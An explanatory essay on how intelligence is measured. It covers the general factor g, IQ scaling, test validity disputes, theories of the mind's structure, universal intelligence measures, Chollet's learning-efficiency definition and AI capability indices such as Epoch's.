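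*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people take two different and varied sets of tests, the general factor (g) from one set correlates highly with the g from the other, so both rank people in much the same order. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* cites work by Johnson and colleagues that found such factors statistically equivalent, provided that each set measures intelligence broadly enough. These results are good evidence that g is more than an accident of one test, but weaker evidence that it covers every ability, because the sets tend to include the same general types of task.

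Test scores also predict success at school. Across 240 samples with 105,185 participants, intelligence tests correlate with school grades at 0.54 after corrections for error and for the limited range of scores in some samples. In another set of 27 studies, covering 42,061 people, the correlation is 0.37. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, here about 29 and 13 per cent. The tests that load most on g tend to predict best. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, found this for the parts of the Wechsler adult intelligence test, but the paper itself argues that the abilities left over after removing g also predict such outcomes.

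### The dispute over job performance

For decades, psychologists quoted a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22.

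The raw correlation in the recent samples was only 0.16. One correction allows for errors in measuring performance, usually disagreement between supervisors rating the same worker. If their ratings have a reliability of 0.60, a value Sackett and colleagues used, the corrected correlation is 0.16 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.21. Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to this correction.

The other correction is for range restriction. An employer who hires only high scorers ends up with employees whose scores are all similar, which hides much of the relation between scores and performance. If scores vary U times as much among applicants as among employees, the usual correction is:

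r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

With U = 1.5, the correction raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.43. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that earlier reviewers applied this correction where it was not justified. The reviewers took their values of U from studies that tested applicants and measured their performance later. But in about 80 per cent of the studies they reviewed, researchers tested people who already had the job, and employers had rarely hired those people on the basis of that test. These employees' scores should therefore vary almost as much as applicants' scores.

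Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that this is an assumption and that the data contradict it. Most of the older results come from the United States Employment Service, whose manual gives the spread of scores in each sample. The spread was narrower than in the working population, whatever the reason. Poor performers may have left, for example, and good ones may have won promotion. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer a method that allows for such indirect restriction, and it raises the correlations a great deal:

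| Type of job | Raw correlation | Corrected for direct restriction | Corrected for indirect restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Complex setting-up work | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Technician and skilled | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The measured spreads are a strong argument for making some correction to the older data, but they don't show how restricted the range is in samples from this century. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the newer studies are a biased selection, but they offer no data to support this. The debate continued in 2025, when they co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues.

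The answer also depends on what counts as performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that general mental ability correlates 0.49 with hands-on tests of job skills and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, before any correction for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues reply that a hands-on test measures what people can do when they try their best, while an employer mostly gets their typical performance.

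The estimated correlations between test scores and job performance range from 0.22 to 0.74, which means the scores account for between 5 and 55 per cent of the variance in performance. Even the lowest estimate would make the scores useful to an employer who has many applicants and little other information about them. But a score can predict performance without measuring a single underlying quantity, just as a country's average income predicts its life expectancy.

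### Three causes that give the same correlations

The usual interpretation of g is that one property of a person raises or lowers performance on every test. *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V (WISC–VFR) for Five Age Groups* explains that, in its pure form, this interpretation implies that scores on different tests would be unrelated among people with the same g. In the four-test example, a single cause produces correlations of 0.5 if every test has a loading of 0.71 on it. Psychologists have proposed mental speed, working memory and brain size, among other things, as that cause, but none is generally accepted.

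The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations do not require a single cause. In his theory, the mind has many independent processes, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 processes, all equally important, and each test uses 500 of them at random. Two tests will then have about 250 in common, and their correlation will be about 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5. In this example, someone who does well on all the tests has many processes that work well, but no general ability causes the high scores.

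van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), repeat three objections to this theory from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should draw on few processes. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage can impair one ability while sparing the rest, which is odd if every ability depends on a large shared pool. These are serious difficulties, but they come from facts other than the existence of positive correlations.

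Van der Maas and colleagues propose a third explanation, which they call mutualism. Mental processes start out unrelated and then help each other grow. A better short-term memory, for instance, makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. They compare this to a lake in which many species benefit one another. Good lakes might be better than bad ones on every measure of water and wildlife, without any single "lake factor" as the cause. Their equation for the growth of each process x is:

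dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here a sets the speed of growth, K is the limit the process would reach by itself, and M is the strength of the help it gets from each other process. Growth stops when:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If there are four processes and every M is 0.16, the final levels correlate at 0.5, even when the limits K are independent and equally variable.

All three models therefore produce the same table of correlations, and factor analysis would give the same 62.5 per cent for the first component. No amount of further data of this type could distinguish the models, but other evidence might. In the mutualism example, raising one process's own limit by one point eventually raises that process by about 1.13 points and each of the others by about 0.27. If a single cause produced the correlations, improving what is specific to one test would leave the others unchanged.

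Mutualism also suggests that g should get stronger as children develop, because the processes begin uncorrelated. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this in the scores of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. g strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and differences in the number of subtests given at each age accounted for much or all of the rise in one measure. This counts against the simple version of mutualism, though the study had important limitations. Later work, such as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017), continues to develop models without a single cause. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes the meaning of g as still under lively debate.

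### Reification and separate intelligences

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused psychologists of reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. Factor analysis produces a number that summarises correlations, and Gould argued that Spearman and his followers had mistaken it for an object in the head. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes a similar step, from deriving a factor mathematically to viewing g as an innate cause of people's scores.

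Psychometricians, who specialise in mental measurement, answer that scientists often infer things they cannot observe and judge them by what they predict. They defend g because it reappears in different test batteries and predicts results outside the test room. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks g is an artefact of the arithmetic, but it doesn't fully answer Gould, because Thomson's processes and mutualism would each produce the same findings even if no single thing corresponded to g. Psychologists who use g only as a summary of scores avoid his charge.

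Gould also relied on the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in the 1930s divided intelligence into about seven primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial ability. Thurstone used the fact that the same correlations can be described in many equally accurate ways. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. The first principal component is general and accounts for 57.5 per cent of the variance. The second, which contrasts verbal with spatial scores, accounts for 27.5 per cent. An analyst can instead "rotate" these two components into a verbal factor and a spatial factor, which describe the same data without a general factor.

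The standard reply is that g reappears as a correlation between the factors. In this example the verbal and spatial factors correlate at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, so they have something in common. If the analyst requires uncorrelated factors, each test has to load on both, which spreads the general part across both factors. The abilities Thurstone identified turned out to be correlated, and he later accepted a general factor above them. Most psychologists now use a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities below it and specific tests at the bottom. Thurstone was right that one number leaves out a lot. Even Spearman found that the common element in two Latin exercises correlated at only 0.86 with the common element in two French exercises, so each language involved something specific to it.

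In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the developmental psychologist Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He based them mostly on evidence from outside testing, such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and leave others intact, and people with one extraordinary talent. Psychometricians reply that test scores for several of these abilities correlate with one another. Even musical talent correlated with every school subject in Spearman's table, at 0.51 to 0.63. Psychometricians also consider some of the others, such as bodily skill, to be talents rather than intelligence.

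The last point is partly a dispute about a word. The correlations count against the idea that Gardner's intelligences vary independently, but they don't rule out separate mechanisms. A car's engine and brakes are separate systems, but expensive cars may tend to have better versions of both.

### What an IQ score means

An IQ score gives a person's position in a population. The test's publisher gives the test to a large sample of people of each age, puts their raw scores in order and converts each rank to a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15:

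IQ = 100 + 15 × number of standard deviations above the average

An IQ score of 115 is higher than about 84 per cent of people's scores, 130 is higher than about 98 per cent, and 145 is higher than about 99.9 per cent. The name "intelligence quotient" comes from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100.

The IQ scale's average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If the average were 500 and the standard deviation 100, a person with an IQ of 130 would score 700, which is 1.4 times the average instead of 1.3 times, although the person is the same. An IQ of zero would mean a position almost seven standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence. Because the scale has no true zero, it is meaningless to say that one person's score makes them "twice as intelligent" as another.

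The unit is almost as doubtful, as the question mark in Stevens's table indicated. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal because the publisher fitted the scores to a bell curve, and no experiment has shown that they are equal amounts of intelligence. An IQ also depends on the population used for comparison. Raw scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, so publishers have had to recalibrate their tests, and the same answers could earn a lower IQ afterward.

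Some psychometricians think they can measure ability better with the Rasch model, which places people and questions on one scale. The difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty equals the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If the questions fit the model, each extra unit of ability, anywhere on the scale, multiplies those odds by about 2.7 on every question. But a person with twice the odds of answering correctly is not obviously twice as intelligent, and a different set of questions might measure something else.

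### Brain size and test scores

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples, covering more than 26,000 people, to compare IQ with brain volume measured in living people. Most reasonable ways of analysing the data put the correlation between larger brains and higher IQ only in the mid-0.20s. If intelligence depended mainly on the amount of neural hardware, the correlation should be much stronger.

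A correlation of 0.25 between brain size and IQ corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ of 100 + 0.25 × 15, or about 104. Among people with brains of that size, scores would still have a standard deviation of about 14.5, compared with 15 for everyone. Brain size is therefore a poor predictor of an individual's score.

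Volume is also a poor measure of computing power, because two brains of the same size can differ in their numbers of neurons and synapses and in how often the cells fire. Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s, so no study has compared it with IQ. The result also comes from the narrow range of human brain sizes, so a large increase in computing power could still matter a great deal, even if small differences in brain volume explain little of the variation in people's scores.

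## Whether minds can be ordered on one scale

An IQ score compares people with other people. To predict when machines will match and then pass human intelligence, a forecaster needs a scale that includes machines too. In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that no such scale exists because intelligence has many dimensions, and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

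### The case against a ladder of minds

Kelly doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. Biologists can measure many separate abilities, but they have no single measure that would settle the order. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. No person could do that, although people are far better at many other things. Calculators and search engines also exceed us in some ways and fall far short in others.

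Kelly compares the single scale to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans on the top rung. Bacteria are as highly evolved as we are, because every living species has an equally long line of ancestors. But equally evolved species can still differ in a particular trait, such as speed in cheetahs and tortoises. The lack of a way to measure animals' intelligence is better evidence against a single scale, though it shows only that nobody knows the order. Kelly concedes that animals might have some general intelligence that we cannot yet measure.

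He also argues from engineering that designers always face trade-offs, so he expects machines to exceed people in many ways without any single machine doing everything better. But trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed. A modern car is faster, safer and more comfortable than one from 1910. A machine would also not have to beat every specialised device to beat people, who are generalists themselves.

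*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes a more careful version of the objection. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments, but there are enormously many of both and no correct way to list or weight them. Someone could build a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible formula that gives a very different result.

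Counting only the tasks that people care about would shorten the list, but the score would partly measure how closely a mind resembles ours. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", terms that describe how similar a mind is to ours without ranking it.

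Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to programs that label images. A change too small for a person to notice can make such a program mistake one object for another. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that the programs respond consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, so an error no person would make need not mean that the program is far below us on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to our own errors with optical illusions. For the same reason, they do not accept a language model's high score on an IQ test as evidence of broad ability.

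They also predict that AI will probably remain weaker than people in some ways for as long as it works differently from them. This does not follow from the absence of a single scale, because a mind could be very unlike ours and still do better at everything we do.

### Three agents, three tests and a fourth agent

Suppose agents A, B and C take three tests, one of memory for places, one of arithmetic and one of conversation, each marked out of ten. To get one number for each agent, we multiply each mark by a weight and add the results. The last three columns show the totals for different sets of weights, with each set listed in the order places, arithmetic, conversation.

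| Agent | Places | Arithmetic | Conversation | 50%, 40%, 10% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

Among the first three agents, A comes top with the first set of weights, B with the second and C with the third. The first and third sets put the three agents in opposite orders. More accurate tests would not settle the order, because the rankings use the same marks and differ only in how much weight they give each ability.

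One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Agent D dominates the other three, so no choice of weights can put any of them ahead of it. "Smarter" has a clear meaning here even though there are three dimensions. The comparison doesn't need equal units either, since it depends only on who did better on each test. But it doesn't show how much smarter D is, which depends on the weights. D's lead over A is 3.2 points with the first set of weights and 6.0 with the third.

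The main reply to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is that someone who is better at every relevant skill is better overall. A baseball centre fielder, for example, has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit with both accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at all of these, and so is plainly the better player. The essay expects machines to pass us in one dimension after another, with no single date on which they become more intelligent.

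The reply refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that any machine will dominate us. It also depends on having a list of abilities. If someone added a fourth test on which D did worse than A, D would no longer dominate A. A commenter on the essay pointed out that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence.

As more abilities are tested, one agent rarely beats another on all of them, unless agents that are good at one ability tend to be good at the others. If two agents are equally likely to win each test and the results are independent, the chance that either wins every test is one in four with three tests and about one in 500,000 with 20.

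### Physical fitness and the limits of correlation

People's abilities tend to correlate, so psychologists can summarise much of the difference in their test scores with g. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) compares this with physical fitness. If we tested people at sprinting, running a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, we would expect all the results to correlate. We could calculate a general factor of fitness from them. This factor would leave out a lot, but we could still reasonably call one person fitter than another.

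The comparison with physical fitness also shows where a single score stops working. A very fit person is helpless on the surface of Venus or at the bottom of the ocean. A factor found by testing people on sports describes how people differ at those sports, and we cannot assume that it would also rank fish or aeroplanes.

A correlation within each of two groups can even reverse when we combine them. Suppose people's scores in arithmetic and conversation correlate at 0.5, and so do the scores of a second kind of mind. In each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 1. The second kind averages 3 points higher than people in arithmetic and 3 points lower in conversation, so each group's averages are 1.5 points from those of an equal mixture. The correlation in the mixture is:

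(0.5 − 1.5 × 1.5) ÷ (1 + 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ −0.54

If the second kind were 3 points better at both, the minus sign in the first bracket would become a plus and the correlation would be 0.85. The correlation therefore depends on which minds we include, and we can't work it out by testing only people.

The reasons people's scores on different mental tests correlate may not apply to other kinds of minds either. All the main explanations of g concern human minds, whether they propose a single cause, a pool of shared processes or abilities that help each other grow. Chollet gives the example of chess. People have to learn to play it well, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. But Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that could play chess without being able to learn anything else.

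The abilities of AI systems could be correlated for reasons specific to AI. Developers may use one training method for many tasks, and they have an incentive to improve whatever a system does worst, just as a car maker would not put an excellent engine in a car with a terrible gearbox. If these effects are strong, a single number could summarise the differences among AI systems quite well, but it still might not be suitable for comparing them with people.

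Chilson and Schwitzgebel think intellectual skills correlate poorly between species and, to some extent, within them. This understates the evidence in humans, because scores on broad tests correlate moderately and very consistently. Their doubts about comparisons between species are better founded.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the boldest attempt to put every possible mind on one scale. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

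Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never give a total reward above 1.
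- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the sum of all the weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit program. The environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4,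 but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward using Occam's razor.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, does better in almost every environment. Deep Blue scores below this simple learner because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest.

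Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on their scale. They thought the human brain might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because it is specialised for information from human senses. A forecaster who wants to know when machines will reach the human level therefore cannot use this scale to find that level.

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. An environment's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some of these may run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter consider this limitation acceptable in a definition. Mathematicians accept a similar limitation when they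 define a random sequence as one without any pattern, since no finite set of tests can check for every pattern.

An approximate test could generate random programs, put the agent in the environments they describe and weight its scores by the programs' complexity. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

The emphasis on simplicity has a serious drawback. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those with 100 bits or fewer determine nearly the whole score. Two agents could therefore differ enormously at law or engineering and get almost the same score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.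 Even someone who accepts it needs to know what counts as simple.

### How the reference machine changes the order

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter's definition requires choosing a reference machine, a computer that can run any program in principle. If we switch to another machine, we can add a translator to each program, so an environment's complexity rises by at most the length of the translator. A fixed difference like this hardly matters for very complex objects. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so even a 20-bit difference can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

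Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that without some restriction on the machine, changing it can alter the order almost completely.

One of their constructions uses an environment in which the first action decides everything. One choice leads to the highest possible reward for ever and the other to no reward at all. They showed that some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. Suppose that, on the original machine, an agent that starts by going left scores 0.3 and one that starts by going right scores 0.7. On a new machine, 99.9 per cent of the weight belongs to an environment that rewards going left:

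left: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.9993

right: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007

The order of the two agents has reversed, although neither has changed. By the same method, Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score as close to zero as they liked while other agents scored close to 1. With another construction, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score, because the machine gives great weight to an environment that stops all rewards as soon as the agent does anything.

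Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and few people would choose one to compare a person with an insect. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could call a machine natural if a short program can translate between it and a standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's (2010) attempt to settle the question by how easily each machine can simulate the others. He found that the calculation has no stable solution.

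This is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem of Model X and Model Y in mathematical form. Choosing the reference machine amounts to choosing the weights, so the formula still depends on a personal choice, even though it seems to replace that choice with a general principle. All reasonable reference machines might still produce the same results for the comparisons that matter. Leike and Hutter's extreme cases do not rule this out, but nobody has proved it.

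They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so dominance cannot provide a universal ranking. If two agents behave differently, at some point they first choose different actions. Some computable environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another does the opposite. Agent D dominated A, B and C only because they were compared on just three tests.

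### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems (1997) show that any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each counted equally. The theorems appear to rule out general intelligence, because human intelligence would do no better than guessing by this measure.

A similar result holds for prediction. There are eight sequences of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. Suppose an agent sees the first two digits and has to predict the third. For each pair of first digits, one sequence ends in 0 and the other in 1, so every prediction rule is right for four of the eight sequences.

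The result changes if the sequences are not equally common. Suppose 000 and 111 each occur 30 per cent of the time, and the other six share the remaining 40 per cent. An agent that always repeats the last digit is now right 73 per cent of the time, and one that always switches is right 27 per cent of the time.

The theorems show that no method is better than another unless some problems count more or occur more often. Any measure of general intelligence must therefore give some problems more weight, whether or not its designers say so. When the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds used the theorems to argue against universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems do not apply because the measure gives simple environments more weight. This is correct, but it makes justifying that weighting more important.

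The theorems also don't show that machines must remain worse than people at something people care about. Real-world problems are a tiny and highly regular part of all possible problems, so one agent could be better than another at all of them and worse only at problems that never occur.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet agrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that no single scale covers all minds. But he thinks we can still measure intelligence usefully if we first choose a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can assess meaningfully at present. His measure is openly centred on people. He notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

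He also objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a program's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. After OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took days to find ways to beat it reliably.

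Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure must allow for three things:

- priors, the knowledge a system has before it starts learning
- experience, the amount of practice or data it gets
- generalisation difficulty, or how far the final test differs from what the system and its developers have already met

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours and the other after 10,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. The difference in intelligence would be greater if the second program already knew a similar game. By his definition, a program that had stored the right move for every position in advance would show no intelligence, however well it played.

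To compare people and machines fairly, he proposes tests that rely only on knowledge people seem to be born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Neither the system nor its developers should have seen the tasks beforehand. Otherwise the developers could solve the puzzles themselves and write the solutions into the program, as developers have done with human IQ tests.

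Chollet's definition removes one serious flaw in comparisons of skill, but it still has the problem of weights, because someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much practice a given amount of prior knowledge is worth. Chollet accepts that valuing one range of tasks over another is subjective, and does not claim that his definition is the only correct one.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but says the everyday idea probably includes more. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a test like ARC may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. If so, doing well on it would be no better evidence of general ability than doing well at chess.

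Slow learning may also matter less for forecasting what machines will be able to do than Chollet's measure suggests. A program that needs a thousand human lifetimes of practice to learn a job can still learn it if someone pays for the computing, and its developers can then copy the trained program as often as they like.

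## Single scores for AI systems

Any single score for different kinds of minds depends on how much weight its maker gives each ability. AI researchers publish such scores anyway, because individual tests soon become too easy. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to reach nearly full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, after which researchers can no longer use it to tell good models apart. A model from 2020 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common. A capability index lets researchers compare them by putting many benchmarks on one scale.

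### Ability, difficulty and slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one number, its ability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams:

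expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

A program adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so the program had to estimate 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings. The method works despite the missing scores as long as the benchmarks have models in common. If one model has taken both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores help show how much harder the second test is.

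Epoch AI gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The index puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so its expected score on ARC-AGI is:

0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.966)) ≈ 0.72, or 72 per cent

The same calculation for an older and a newer OpenAI model gives:

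| Model | Index | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 125.8 | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 167 | 85% | 99% |

By these predictions, ARC-AGI separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 very clearly, but Astra scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can barely distinguish it from more capable models. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range of capability.

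The best score on the index rose by 41 points between March 2023 and September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, Epoch AI has measured a steady gain of 14 points a year.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for IQ. Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every ability and every difficulty without changing any predicted score, so Astra's 167 points do not make it 1.3 times as capable as GPT-4. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged.

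Someone therefore has to fix two points on the scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice does not change the ratio of one difference to another. On Epoch AI's scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 24.2 points and the step from GPT-5 to Astra is 17, or 70 per cent as large.

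It is harder to say whether a 10-point step is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory it should be. In the formula, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. But this follows from the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent, so that equal steps in ability add equal marks. It predicted scores about as well, so the data can't show which spacing is right. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that every measure of AI capability has this weakness, and likens the index to IQ.

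The choice of benchmarks also matters. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without changing any questions. Ho and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the trend by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The best models' yearly gain, 0.55 units on the study's scale, stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95 per cent of the trials. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, though all the trials drew on the same collection, which Ho and colleagues think leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

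### One factor or several

The index is based on the assumption that one ability lies behind all the scores. Researchers have examined this assumption with factor analysis, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The first factor often accounts for more of the variance in scores than the 40 to 60 per cent that g usually accounts for in people.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loads above 0.76 on it. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the first component also accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across eight tests in Danish. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a general factor that accounts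 for 65.6 per cent of the variance in 12 tests, and a weaker second factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, from the smallest sample. The first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. If all five were equally correlated, the correlation between any two would be about 0.88. But the paper also adds a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. In this sample, MMLU-Pro scores have a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on HumanEval, a test of writing code.

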